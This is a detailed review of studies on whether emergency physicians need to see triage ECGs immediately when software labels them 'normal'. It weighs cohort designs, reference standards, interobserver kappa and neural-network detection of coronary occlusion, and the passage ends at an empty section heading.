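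Deutsch and colleagues had the strongest standard of the four studies because they sought a final diagnosis for every patient. Research associates reviewed each chart, and Deutsch rechecked the 74 disagreements and a random 341 of the others. Repeat troponin tests would reveal most heart attacks that the ECG did not show. The researchers found no heart attacks, so if the diagnoses were right, the cohort had no OMIs either, since an OMI is a heart attack. Their caution that they did not directly address OMI therefore seems too modest.

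Some diagnoses could have been wrong because the researchers did not follow patients after the visit. A patient sent home by mistake and treated elsewhere the next day would be counted as healthy. The summary of discharge diagnoses also seems to cover only the patients whose normal reading the cardiologists disputed. Eight of those patients had no diagnosis, for reasons such as leaving before a physician saw them. Although they were few, a missed heart attack was more likely among them than in the rest of the cohort.

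The researchers also planned to count any cardiologist's reading of "consider ischemia", as well as STEMI. Cardiologists moved 61 tracings from one of the two normal labels to "borderline" or "abnormal". None of these was a STEMI, but the written results don't give the number that suggested ischemia.

### How complete the Baystate cohort is

Deutsch and colleagues recruited from June 2018 to October 2021 with a pause of about 18 months for the pandemic, which leaves roughly 23 months. They report including every adult whose triage ECG was labeled "normal" or "otherwise normal". Earlier, at the same hospital, Villarroel and colleagues logged 1,768 triage ECGs in four months, of which 44.9% had one of these labels. That is about 200 a month, or roughly 4,500 in 23 months. By this estimate, the cohort of 2,275 contains about half of the eligible ECGs.

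The estimate is rough and may be too low. The department sees about 8,000 patients with chest pain a year, or some 15,000 in 23 months, but the rate Villarroel and colleagues recorded gives only about 10,000 triage ECGs for all symptoms over the same period. Part of the difference may be that many patients with chest pain arrive by ambulance and may never pass through triage, but the earlier count may also have missed some ECGs.

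The missing half of Deutsch and colleagues' tracings seems to consist almost entirely of ones labeled "normal." Villarroel and colleagues found three "normal" tracings for every "otherwise normal" one. At that ratio, Deutsch and colleagues would have about 3,400 "normal" tracings and 1,100 "otherwise normal" ones. They have 1,105 "otherwise normal" tracings, but only 1,170 "normal" ones, about a third of the expected number.

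The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 1,000 tracings with each label, and staff may have stopped keeping the more common kind once they had enough. If so, the missing tracings would resemble the others, and leaving them out would shrink the sample without biasing the result. The paper does not mention such a cut-off.

The study may have missed some patients because of how staff collected the tracings. A technician took each ECG to a physician, walked back to triage, and only then printed a copy for the researchers' box. If the physician saw something alarming, the technician may have spent the next several minutes helping to move the patient, and might then have forgotten to print the copy. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but because the result was zero, two or three missing patients would be enough to change it.

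### A cohort without a single heart attack

On Dr. Smith's ECG Blog (2024), Stephen Smith raises a more basic objection to the same study. He argues that patients among whom nobody had ACS "could not possibly support their conclusion". He reasons that heart attacks without a full blockage usually leave the ECG normal or nearly normal, so a group of patients with normal ECGs should include some with ACS, however good the program is. If it includes none, the patients were at unusually low risk.

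Even a perfect reader of ECGs would pass some patients with ACS. Smith and colleagues cite a very large study in which 7.9% of people with heart attacks had a normal ECG. A good program therefore doesn't explain why the researchers, who collected only tracings that the computer had passed, found no ACS.

The other cohorts also suggest that Baystate was unusual. Winters and colleagues reported two patients with coronary procedures, and Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues reported three with urgent changes in management, for a total of five in 2,040. If Baystate had the same underlying rate, the chance that all five would occur in the other two cohorts would be only about 2%. The events are not quite alike, so this figure is only suggestive. Baystate also admitted just 1.4% of its cohort, whereas the 21 admitted patients with significant ECG differences alone made up 2.1% of the cohort that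 Winters and colleagues studied.

Smith's conclusion still goes too far. If patients at Baystate with computer-normal tracings hardly ever have ACS, they lose very little by waiting, whether that is because the software is accurate or because they were at low risk to begin with. The low risk does limit how far the result applies to other hospitals. Nobody can measure how often the 12SL program would read a blocked artery as normal in a cohort that had none, so the result is of little use to a department with older or sicker patients.

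### Deferral itself was hardly tested

Technicians at Baystate immediately showed every tracing in the cohort to an attending physician, and emergency physicians in Quebec also read tracings in real time. The Hughes and Winters teams both present deferral as a change from existing practice, so physicians at their hospitals were presumably reviewing tracings early too. All four teams observed patients under immediate review and inferred what would have happened without it.

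The inference is fairly safe for Baystate, because if no patient had ACS, no delay in reading an ECG could have delayed treatment for it. It is less safe for Quebec, where three patients needed urgent care and got it in a department where a physician saw the tracing early. Under deferral, their outcomes would have depended on how long they waited to see a physician and on what else, such as a troponin result, would have alerted staff. Winters and colleagues conclude that immediate review would not have changed their patients' course in the emergency department, but they observed only that no patient had an emergency catheterization.

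None of the four teams could measure how a computer reading of "normal" affects triage staff who know that no physician will check it. Stanley and colleagues had the chance to study this because their hospital did stop the reviews, but they did not record whether any patient was harmed.

In at least one reported case, no physician saw the tracing. *A middle-aged woman with chest pain and a “normal” ECG in triage*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a woman at a community hospital whose ECG the 12SL program read as "Sinus bradycardia. Normal ECG." She later collapsed in triage with ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood. The staff resuscitated her, and she survived without brain damage. The main artery at the front of her heart was completely blocked.

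Smith says in the same post that the ECG appears normal at first glance. He identifies the blockage with a formula that combines the height of the ST segment in one lead, the size of certain waves and the length of the QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). A physician who looked at the ECG for half a minute between other tasks might well have called it normal. The case shows how badly a patient can fare when review is deferred, but it isn't clear that showing the ECG to a physician would have prevented the arrest.

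### Other software and other diseases

At least three of the four cohorts used the 12SL program, which has had several versions. Chiu and colleagues found versions numbered from 16 to 23 in use at their hospital between 2011 and 2023. Physicians edited 42% of the program's reports in 2011 and 2012, 48% in 2015 and 2016, and 18% in 2023, though changes in the physicians' habits may explain part of the decline. Even so, the software that Hughes and colleagues tested in 2014 is probably worse than what GE sells now, so the older results may somewhat understate how well the program would perform at a hospital with a new machine.

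These studies' results may be too optimistic for a hospital that uses another manufacturer's machine. In the post about the woman who collapsed, Smith reports a comparison of two programs on 1,473 emergency department ECGs. A rule-based program called Veritas labeled 364 of them normal, and five of those (1.4%) were emergencies. That is three times the rate Hughes and colleagues found, although Smith does not define an emergency and the two figures may not measure the same thing. A neural-network model from the company Cardiologs labeled 493 normal and missed two emergencies. If that difference holds up, better software could let a department defer more tracings at less risk. Smith has an interest in this result. He wrote elsewhere on the blog that he was working with a company that makes neural-network software for ECGs.

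The cohorts are also mostly about coronary arteries, and an ECG can reveal other dangers. Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Cases 51* warns that tracings with a "normal" label can hide three of them:

- **Hyperkalemia**, a high level of potassium in the blood, which can stop the heart.
- **Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome**, an extra electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers that can cause dangerously fast rhythms.
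- **Brugada syndrome**, an inherited condition that can cause sudden death and may first come to light when someone faints.

A study that counts only STEMIs, ACS and catheterizations will miss all of these. DiFabio and Patel mention potassium-type disturbances as one reason the Baystate results would not change their practice. Hughes and colleagues handled this better by asking their physicians about anything that would alter triage. Winters and colleagues checked potassium and found six patients with a clearly high level, above 6.0. Only one of the six had a potentially significant ECG change that the computer had missed. An early look at the ECG would probably not have helped the other five, since the cardiologist saw nothing important on it either.

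### The objections in print and the reply

Critics have responded to the cohort studies in at least three published pieces, all co-written by Meyers and Smith. *Emergency physicians should be shown all triage ECGs* (Litell, Meyers and Smith, 2019) argues that physicians should see even the tracings that the computer calls normal. Of the four cohorts, only the one from North Carolina had been published by then. Smith had already argued on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog that 222 computer-normal tracings were far too few to justify leaving any ECG unread. He was right, but the objection is somewhat weaker now that there are 20 times as many tracings. More tracings don't help much, though, if the method of checking them can't detect a miss.

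Bracey, Meyers and Smith (2022) responded to Winters and colleagues with a letter, *Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG, including those with a computer interpretation of “normal”*. The letter included an ECG that the computer had reportedly called normal. Its findings went unrecognized, which delayed treatment. Holmes and two colleagues, all authors on the cohort study, replied that their original article has a table of every patient who had a catheterization after a computer-normal ECG, so readers can judge those cases. They accepted that the evidence is limited until more studies are complete, but argued that the best evidence comes from large cohorts, which support not interrupting physicians to review computer-normal ECGs.

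Holmes and colleagues are right that only a cohort can show how often the program misses a heart attack. A single tracing proves only that it can, which no one disputes. But their own cohort is a poor answer to this tracing, because if nobody recognizes the findings and treatment comes late, the patient may well have no catheterization within four hours. Winters and colleagues would then have counted the case in favor of deferral.

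McLaren, Meyers, Smith and Chartier (2025) answered the Quebec study with a letter, *What is the gold standard for ECG interpretation*. They argue, as McLaren does on the blog, that researchers should judge the computer by the patient's outcome.

Reviewers with less at stake were also hesitant. Clay Smith, who covered the study by Winters and colleagues for JournalFeed, agreed that the patterns computers miss are rare but thought relying on the computer to rule out STEMI was a bad idea. He would rather cut the pop-ups in electronic records. Emergency Medical Minute described the same study as reassuring but still advised physicians to keep screening ECGs as the guidelines recommend. REBEL EM was more favorable to the North Carolina study and said deferral would be feasible to try once other researchers had replicated the result.

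The tracing that Bracey, Meyers and Smith printed is also a problem for the critics, because if a physician had already looked at it and seen nothing wrong, immediate review did not help that patient. Immediate review protects people with a blocked artery and a computer-normal ECG only if the physician can spot, in a few seconds and without a history, an abnormality that the program missed.

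## What happened when emergency physicians re-read the "normal" tracings

In England, Tabner and colleagues asked two emergency physicians to read triage ECGs that the computer had read as normal, and their answers differed sharply from the cohort results. The researchers randomly selected 40 of these ECGs from patients without chest pain, recorded at the Royal Derby Hospital between July 2017 and July 2018. Each physician read all 40 without knowing anything about the patients, the computer's reading or the outcomes, and said which tracings called for a change in triage management.

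At least one of the two physicians wanted a change for 48% of the tracings, and both wanted one for 13%. If a "normal" label counts as wrong whenever either physician wants a change, the NPV is 53% (95% confidence interval 37 to 67%), compared with the 99% that Hughes and colleagues had reported. Tabner and colleagues concluded that staff should keep showing triage ECGs to an emergency physician immediately, regardless of the computer's reading.

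This pilot study included only 40 tracings, too few to support firm conclusions. It also excluded patients with chest pain, so it provides little evidence about the patients most likely to be having a heart attack. However, it seems to be the only study in which emergency physicians read an unfiltered sample of computer-normal tracings with the label hidden.

The changes the physicians asked for included "review patient", "obtain blood gas" and "review old ECGs". Some of these could be urgent. For example, a physician who suspected hyperkalemia would want a blood gas because it gives a potassium result within minutes. Reviewing old ECGs, however, often just confirms that the patient's tracing has looked the same for years.

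In *ECG Cases 1*, McLaren (2019) describes a 70-year-old with chest tightness and a computer-normal ECG. The ST elevation was too slight to meet STEMI criteria, but it was absent from an earlier tracing, and the main artery at the front of the heart was completely blocked. The Derby physicians had no earlier tracing and couldn't see the patient, so it was sensible to ask for one or the other when they had mild doubts. On a real shift, a glance at the patient would have settled some of those doubts within a minute. The 48% is therefore best read as the share of tracings that made a physician want more information. It doesn't show how many of those patients were in danger, and Tabner and colleagues say that further research has to connect such readings with what happens to the patients.

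### How 65% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.17

The percentages correspond to 19 of the 40 tracings (48%) for which at least one physician wanted a change and 5 (13%) for which both did. The physicians disagreed on 14 tracings, and neither wanted a change for 21. They therefore gave the same answer for 26 of the 40, or 65%.

Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Two people who flagged tracings at random would still match fairly often, because most of their answers would be "no". The *kappa* statistic corrects for this. It is 0 when two readers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

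The two physicians raised 24 flags between them (two for each of the 5 shared tracings and one for each of the 14 others), or 12 each if they flagged equally often:

| | Second physician: change | Second physician: no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First physician: change** | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| **First physician: no change** | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| **Total** | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Each physician said "change" 30% of the time and "no change" 70% of the time. By chance they would both say "change" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of tracings and both say "no change" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

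(0.65 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.17

This matches the published figure. Put another way, luck alone would have produced between three and four shared flags, and the physicians had five.

The even split of the 14 is an assumption, but the published kappa is consistent with little else. If one physician had raised all 14, kappa would have been 0.27. The two physicians therefore raised concerns about equally often, but mostly about different tracings.

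The NPV depends heavily on how one counts the 14 tracings for which only one physician wanted a change. Counting only the changes both physicians wanted raises it from 53% to 88% (35 of 40), with a confidence interval of roughly 74 to 95%. In a department, only one physician looks at each tracing, and the average NPV for a single reader is 70%. On these figures, a physician would want something done about three in ten computer-normal tracings, but another physician would choose a largely different set.

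Cardiologists did no better than the emergency physicians. In the Lancashire cohort, the two cardiologists whom Stanley and colleagues recruited disagreed on 38 of the 153 computer-normal tracings, for a raw agreement of 75%. If each objected to about the same number of tracings, their kappa is also 0.17.

The likely reason is that the computer had already removed the clearly abnormal tracings, leaving those that were either plainly normal or debatable, and readers tend to disagree about the debatable ones. Physicians agree much better across the full range of tracings. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* (Perrichot, Vaittinada Ayar and colleagues, 2023) compared emergency physicians with cardiologists on 905 unselected ECGs and found a kappa of 0.73 for how urgent each tracing was.

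The low kappa is still a problem for the Derby conclusion. If physicians can barely agree on which computer-normal tracings need action, then the decision from an immediate review depends a good deal on which physician does it. But with only 40 tracings, the true kappa could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so agreement may be better than it seemed.

### Why North Carolina reported 99%

Hughes and colleagues also asked two emergency physicians nearly the same question, but showed them only the 13 tracings that a cardiologist had disputed. They counted the other 209 as correct without having an emergency physician re-read them. If the Derby researchers had done the same, most of their 19 flagged tracings might never have reached the two readers.

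This filter explains much of the gap, though probably not all. A cardiologist had already objected to those 13 tracings, so they should have caused more concern than a random sample. Yet the North Carolina physicians raised one flag in 26 readings, or 4%, against 30% in Derby. The two pairs of physicians must have had very different ideas of what deserves a change in triage care. The one flag in North Carolina was "bed immediately", a much more urgent change than "review old ECGs".

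The Baystate study had a similar filter. Deutsch and colleagues planned to have emergency physicians re-read a tracing only if a cardiologist had read it as a STEMI or the patient had a final diagnosis of ACS. No tracing met either criterion, so the re-reading did not take place.

In Quebec, emergency physicians read every tracing in real time and disagreed with only 23 of the 1,051 "normal" labels (2%). The question may partly explain the difference from Derby, since a physician can accept a tracing as normal and still want to see the patient. But the Quebec physicians may also have been influenced by the word "normal", which was presumably printed at the top of the tracings they read during routine work.

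### Cardiologist, emergency physician or outcome

In an experiment reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation* (2017), readers were more accurate when the computer offered a correct diagnosis and substantially less accurate when it offered only an incorrect one. Their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. *ECG Computer interpretation errors* (McLaren, 2022) cites earlier research in which cardiologists reviewing tracings from patients they weren't treating were more likely to accept the computer's reading.

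The cardiologists in North Carolina, and perhaps those at Baystate, could have been swayed by the computer's reading. This would hide the errors that a study of missed heart attacks is meant to find, because when a cardiologist accepts a wrong "normal", the study counts it as correct. Litell, Meyers and Smith raised this problem with the North Carolina study in 2019. In a passage that McLaren quotes, they objected to the use of "non-blinded expert review rather than outcome" as the reference standard.

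With the label hidden, a cardiologist's reading could still be wrong. In the study by Perrichot and colleagues, the cardiologists did not know what the emergency physician had written, and an ECG expert settled the 296 disagreements. The expert sided with the cardiologist 150 times, with the emergency physician 81 times and with neither 65 times. The expert therefore rejected the cardiologist's reading in almost half of the disputed cases, or 16% of all tracings. The comparison is a little unfair to the cardiologists, who knew at most why the patient had come in, while the emergency physicians were treating the patient.

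Difficult tracings divide cardiologists even more. Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, gave three interventional cardiologists, the specialists who reopen arteries, 33 ECGs that had puzzled emergency physicians in Lausanne. Thirteen of the patients had a blocked or nearly blocked artery. The cardiologists found 8, 11 and 8 of the 13, and all three agreed on only 18 of the 33 tracings. These ECGs were much harder to read than a day's triage ECGs. But a computer-normal tracing from someone with a blocked artery is also likely to be hard to read, and a study needs a reference standard that is reliable on such tracings.

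Outcome is a better standard for heart attacks, but the final diagnosis can depend on how quickly physicians acted. In a comment on McLaren's post about the Quebec study, Stephen Smith says that in an unpublished analysis, only time to treatment had an independent effect on whether patients left the hospital with a diagnosis of STEMI or non-STEMI. He says neither the ECG criteria nor a blocked artery had one. If that holds up, a missed blockage will tend to be recorded as a non-STEMI.

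In one case from McLaren's 2022 collection, physicians missed the signs of a blockage on a 50-year-old's tracing that the computer had read as normal. They admitted the patient with a diagnosis of non-STEMI and found a 99% blockage the next day. The patient received treatment 22 hours after arrival. A study that counted only final diagnoses of STEMI would have recorded the "normal" label as safe.

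An outcome shows that the patient was ill, but it doesn't show that a physician could have known it from the ECG. Some heart attacks leave the first tracing normal, and counting them as computer errors exaggerates the harm of deferring physician review.

The harm from deferral falls on patients who had a dangerous condition and a tracing that would have prompted a physician to act sooner. Identifying them requires both patient outcomes and emergency physicians' readings. The Derby study has readings but no outcomes. Most of the cohorts have some information about outcomes, but emergency physicians did not independently re-read the whole sample. A convincing study would take a large set of computer-normal tracings, follow every patient, and have several emergency physicians read the tracings of those who turned out to be ill, mixed with others and with the labels hidden.

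### The 68-year-old woman in Quebec

One patient in the study by Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues shows how much the choice of standard matters. She was 68 and came in with what the researchers call atypical chest pain, and the computer read her ECG as normal. The emergency physician noted ST elevation in several leads but described it as concave and without reciprocal changes, features physicians usually find reassuring. When her troponin came back positive, the staff arranged an emergency catheterization. A cardiologist who saw her the next day described slight ST elevation on the first tracing, and her final diagnosis was STEMI.

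The cardiologist who read the same tracing for the study, without knowing the outcome, called it normal, so the computer was right by that standard. The emergency physician's reading and the patient's outcome both contradict the "normal" label. The researchers called the diagnosis of STEMI "contentious" because her first ECG did not meet the criteria.

They may well be right about the criteria, but the name of the diagnosis hardly matters, because she had an emergency that the label did not reveal. McLaren is somewhat unfair in accusing the researchers of trusting the computer's printout over a blocked artery, since they did include her among the three patients whose care changed. McLaren's stronger criticism is that the paper gives no figure for how common blocked arteries were in the department, so readers can't tell how many chances the program had to miss one.

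Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the 2025 letter in which McLaren and three colleagues argued that patient outcome should be the standard.

Smith considers the woman's ECG diagnostic of a blockage affecting several walls of the heart, although he already knew the final diagnosis when he read it. The emergency physician saw the same ST elevation, but as far as the published description shows, the troponin result led to the catheterization. Her case is therefore good evidence that the computer can miss a heart attack, but not that immediate review speeds up treatment.

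### How accurately emergency physicians read ECGs

The Derby physicians' readings are a useful standard only if emergency physicians are good at reading ECGs. EMOttawa's *Computer based ECG interpretation its use in the ED* (2021) summarizes a review of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, in which accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practicing physicians and 75% for cardiologists. Solano (2026) gives nearly identical figures and explains that a reading counted as accurate if it matched a single agreed answer for that ECG. These are broad averages, and some of the errors counted against physicians could be ones that would make no difference at triage.

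Readings made during real work look more accurate. Perrichot and colleagues collected readings from senior physicians in two emergency departments and an ambulance service near Paris. The physicians recognized all 9 STEMIs and 10 of the 11 tracings that suggested a non-STEMI heart attack. They also called 6 other tracings STEMI. With only 9 STEMIs, though, the true detection rate for STEMI could be as low as 66%.

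In the same data, the physicians called 434 tracings normal. The cardiologists and the expert judged 373 of these normal and 39 to have minor changes, but they found significant abnormalities in 19 and urgent ones in 3 (0.7%). The computer seems to miss something important in the cohorts about as often as the physicians missed an urgent abnormality here, though the studies counted different things and the Paris tracings were not all from triage.

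A study from Busan, South Korea, is less encouraging. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked treating physicians' first written readings on days when they worked without the AI software being tested. The physicians identified 41 of 60 STEMIs (68%) and correctly cleared 49 of 58 other tracings (84%). Those 118 tracings are a small part of the 763 visits on those days, and about half showed a STEMI, so they do not represent the usual mix at triage. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of its expert panel, giving two physicians in one place and five in another. The result still fits the Baystate simulation, where physicians missed nearly one in five STEMIs.

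Emergency physicians do about as well when judged against angiograms as they did in Busan. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) showed 36 tracings to five specialists and five residents in emergency medicine in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*. All the patients had gone for emergency angiography, and 24 had a blocked artery. By majority vote, the specialists found 16 of the 24 and wrongly flagged one of the other 12 patients. The residents found 15 but wrongly flagged six. A neural-network model called Queen of Hearts found 23 and wrongly flagged four, which suggests that most of the blockages the specialists missed had left some sign on the ECG.

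Someone had already been worried enough about those patients to send them for an angiogram, so many of their tracings were probably easier to read than the ones a computer calls normal. In a series of proven heart attacks that McLaren (2023) summarizes, 16 patients had a first ECG labeled "normal" or "otherwise normal", and emergency physicians recognized the problem in real time in six. Ken Grauer, an editor of Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, comments on the same post that a trained physician should need less than five seconds to spot most such blockages, but he concedes that too many clinicians still overlook them.

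## Studies that started from proven heart attacks

Those 16 patients come from a study by McLaren, Meyers, Smith and Chartier (2023), who collected cases of heart attack and looked back at the computer's label on each patient's first ECG. The cohort studies instead collected computer-normal tracings and waited for heart attacks to turn up. Starting from heart attacks is a much quicker way to find the patients the dispute is about, since a cohort of 2,000 normal tracings may not contain any, but it can't show how rare these patients are.

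### Seven years of Code STEMI calls

A Code STEMI is the emergency call that assembles the catheterization team for a suspected STEMI. Kusterbeck's *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* examined these calls at two urban academic emergency departments from 2016 to 2022 and found 536 that led to an angiogram. In 394 of these patients, the angiogram showed a culprit lesion (the clot or narrowing responsible for the heart attack) that needed treatment. The computer had labeled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 16 of the 394, or 4.1%. With numbers this small, the true share could be from about 2.5% to 6.5%.

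McLaren reports in *Four patients with chest pain and ‘normal’ ECG* that emergency physicians recognized the problem in real time in six of the 16 patients (37.5%). These six reached the catheterization laboratory a mean of 80 minutes after arrival, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. American guidelines aim to reopen the artery within 90 minutes, so on average the first group was roughly on time and the second was about two and a half hours late.

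The physicians' early recognition surely saved time, but the study can't show how much of the difference was due to it. The two groups probably had different tracings. A patient whose ECG already shows a blockage on arrival is easier to recognize than one whose artery closes completely an hour later, and nobody could have acted that early for the second patient. With only ten people in a group, one who waits most of a day also changes the mean a lot.

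Deferral would have put the six recognized patients at risk. The other ten gained little from early review, assuming a physician looked at their tracings on arrival, because nobody acted on what the tracings showed.

In ten of the 16 cases (not the same ten as the unrecognized ones), staff called a Code STEMI although the program never printed "STEMI" on any tracing. They relied on ECG changes they saw themselves, new weakness in part of the heart wall on ultrasound, or pain that would not stop. Kusterbeck reports that 18 of the 536 calls followed a first ECG labeled normal. That means about two of those 18 turned out not to need treatment, compared with 140 of the other 518, presumably because physicians overrode a "normal" label only when they felt sure.

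### What the 4% leaves out

The 4.1% is the share of the heart attacks studied that began with an ECG the computer labeled normal. A technician holding a computer-normal ECG needs to know how many such ECGs come from patients having a heart attack. Calculating that share requires the total number of computer-normal triage ECGs at the two departments over the seven years, but the researchers studied only Code STEMI patients. If there were 20,000 computer-normal ECGs, the 16 patients would account for one in 1,250. If there were 100,000, they would account for one in 6,250. The 4.1% would be the same in both cases, so it does not contradict the cohort of 2,275 in which Deutsch and colleagues found no STEMI.

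McLaren points out that the 4.1% may also be too low, because the series included patients only if someone eventually called a Code STEMI. This excludes the patients whose diagnosis was delayed longest by a normal label. If clinicians relied on the label until an angiogram the next day, the hospital would have treated the patient for a non-STEMI heart attack, and the researchers would never have seen the tracing.

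The excluded group is large. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) identified 467 patients with OMI in five Swedish emergency departments. Only 43% left with a diagnosis of STEMI, while 44% were diagnosed with non-STEMI and the rest had an unspecified diagnosis. The STEMI share among all Swedish OMIs must be higher than 43%, because ambulances there take many obvious STEMIs straight to the catheterization laboratory.

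Evidence also links slow treatment to a non-STEMI diagnosis. Nunes de Alencar, Meyers and colleagues (2025), in *Door-to-Balloon Time Outperforms ST-Segment Elevation*, studied 410 heart attacks at two American hospitals. This appears to be the analysis Smith mentioned on his blog before publication. The cardiologist's final diagnosis of STEMI or non-STEMI matched the speed of treatment (under or over two hours) in 94% of patients. It matched the ECG criteria in 82% and the presence of a blocked artery in 74%. Of the 166 patients with little or no flow through the artery, 54 received a diagnosis of non-STEMI.

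Nunes de Alencar and colleagues conclude that meeting the time target largely determines the diagnosis. They argue that the diagnosis can't have influenced the speed, because the cardiologist enters it after the procedure. But a cardiologist who is convinced from the start that an artery is blocked will hurry and later write "STEMI", so that conviction could explain both the speed and the diagnosis. Either way, slowly treated blockages tend to end up among the non-STEMIs, and a series of Code STEMI calls like McLaren's will miss many of them.

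Two things limit how far the 4.1% should rise. Smith and colleagues note that computers usually label the ECGs of non-STEMI patients "nonspecific" rather than "normal", and under deferral those ECGs would still go to a physician. Some of the 16 first tracings may also have been truly normal, in which case the program made no mistake. Probably more than 4% of all patients with blocked arteries have a first ECG that the computer reads as normal, but these studies don't show how many more.

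Strunk (2024) reviewed the study for JournalFeed in *Emergent Cath Lab Activations with “Normal” Computer ECG Interpretations* and considered the number of such patients relatively small but significant. Strunk plans to keep reading ECGs promptly regardless of the computer's interpretation.

### The signs the programs missed

One of the four tracings that McLaren published came from a patient with chest pain whose right coronary artery, which usually supplies the underside of the heart, was completely blocked. GE's 12SL program called the ECG normal. An earlier tracing from the same patient makes the changes easier to see:

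- **Subtle ST elevation.** The ST segment had risen slightly in the inferior leads, which face the underside of the heart. The rise was too small to meet STEMI criteria.
- **Reciprocal changes.** In lead aVL, which views the heart from roughly the opposite side, the ST segment had sunk. It had also sunk in V2, at the front of the chest, which can be the mirror image of an injury at the back.
- **T-wave changes.** The T waves in V4 to V6 were larger than before. The inferior T waves had been upside down on the old tracing and now pointed upward. Physicians call this pseudonormalization, because the new tracing looks healthier than the old one although the patient is sicker.

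A related sign is the hyperacute T wave, which is too tall and broad for the QRS complex before it. A T wave of ordinary height can therefore be hyperacute if it follows a very small QRS complex.

These changes were all small, but a rise on one side of the heart combined with a fall on the other is much harder to explain as healthy variation than either change alone. The emergency physician noticed the combination immediately and repeated the ECG. The second tracing showed more elevation, though still not enough to meet the criteria, and the patient reached the catheterization laboratory 52 minutes after arrival.

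A rule-based program can easily miss such a combination, because it generally considers reciprocal changes only after the ST elevation has crossed a limit.

In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal” by Conventional Algorithms*, Smith and colleagues examined 57 tracings from patients with OMI that computers had labeled "normal" or "otherwise normal." They found reciprocal changes on 46 (81%), subtle ST elevation on 46, largely the same tracings, and hyperacute T waves on 41 (72%). Four tracings met the full STEMI criteria, so subtle findings can't explain why the programs missed those. The culprit was most often the artery at the front of the heart, in 18 of 42 patients. The circumflex artery, which runs around the side and back, and its branches accounted for only nine, although physicians often expect blockages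 that don't show on the ECG to be there.

These percentages show how often the signs appear in patients who had a blockage. The signs are useful only if they are much rarer in people without one, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no healthy patients for comparison. "Subtle ST elevation", for example, is easy to find in healthy tracings.

Readers also do much better when they know what to look for. Ken Grauer recognized all four of McLaren's cases within seconds, but he knew that the patients had chest pain and was reading their ECGs for a post about missed heart attacks. The cardiologists who gave the final readings called the first patient's ECG normal, though the patient had a completely blocked artery, and called the second patient's "otherwise normal", though that patient had a 99% blockage.

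### A cardiac arrest in the waiting area

The woman described earlier, who collapsed in triage before any physician had seen the ECG that the computer read as normal, had none of the obvious signs. Smith writes on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog that the ST elevation across the front of her chest was within normal limits, but he argues that such elevation is healthy only when the QRS complexes are tall and the QT interval is short. Her QRS complexes were small. Her QT interval, corrected for heart rate, was 455 milliseconds, which Smith lists as normal and which suggested a blockage only in combination with the other measurements. His formula gave a score of 27.9, which he considers diagnostic of a blockage in the main artery at the front of the heart.

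This single case is enough to show that a "normal" label does not rule out a completely blocked artery, and that such a patient will not always be stable enough to wait. The same post links to three more cases in which a patient with a computer-normal ECG went into cardiac arrest.

By March 2025, McLaren could point to more than 50 cases on the blog in which the computer had called a diagnostic ECG normal. Smith and colleagues estimate that American emergency departments record at least 20 million ECGs a year for chest pain and similar symptoms. Dividing the first number by the second wouldn't give a meaningful error rate, because physicians submit a striking case only if they discover the mistake, know about the blog and take the trouble.

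Recognizing the blockage early might not have prevented the woman's cardiac arrest, but she would probably have been on a heart monitor with a defibrillator nearby when it happened. The post doesn't give the time between the ECG and her collapse.

### A neural-network model re-reads 42 patients' tracings

If physicians miss some of these signs and rule-based programs miss more, better software might resolve the dispute. In the same 2025 study, Smith and colleagues tested Queen of Hearts, a model trained to detect OMI. They gave it every tracing recorded before the angiogram in 42 patients with proven OMI, each of whom had at least one tracing that a computer had called normal. The model flagged OMI on the first ECG in 34 of the 42 (81%).

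The conventional program had labeled five of those 42 first ECGs abnormal, so deferral would not have affected them. Of the 37 it labeled normal, the model flagged 29 (78%). The model labeled six "not OMI" with high confidence, which the researchers treated as a normal reading. In the eight patients whose heart attack the conventional program eventually detected, the model flagged OMI an average of 69 minutes earlier.

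The researchers chose patients in a way that makes these results look better than they would in ordinary use. Most cases came from Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, and one co-author supplied another 11 from a Minneapolis emergency department. The study included only patients with at least one tracing that the computer had labeled normal and Smith had recognized as OMI, so it left out patients whose blockage produced no sign Smith could see. The 81% is therefore closer to a measure of how often the model agrees with an expert on tracings the expert found convincing. The researchers did exclude 17 cases whose ECGs had been used to train the model.

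The study also included only patients with heart attacks, so it can't show how often the model raises a false alarm. Software that labeled every tracing "OMI" would have scored 100%. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier test in which the model correctly cleared 97.7% of patients without OMI. They add that nobody knows how often it would fail to call a healthy tracing normal with high confidence, which is the figure a department would most need to use the model for deferral.

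Three of the seven researchers, Smith, Meyers and Herman, hold shares in the model's maker, Powerful Medical. Herman is also its chief medical officer, and Meyers works for it. They report that the company itself played no part in the study.

The paper also misdescribes a study that supports its position. It lists four publications as purporting to show that physicians need not review a computer-normal ECG, but one of them is the Derby pilot by Tabner and colleagues, who concluded that staff should keep showing these tracings to a physician immediately. The cohort study by Winters and colleagues, which does favor deferral, is missing from the references. Misclassifying the Derby pilot doesn't affect the results for the 42 patients, but it makes the literature look more one-sided than it is.

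### Tests on consecutive emergency patients

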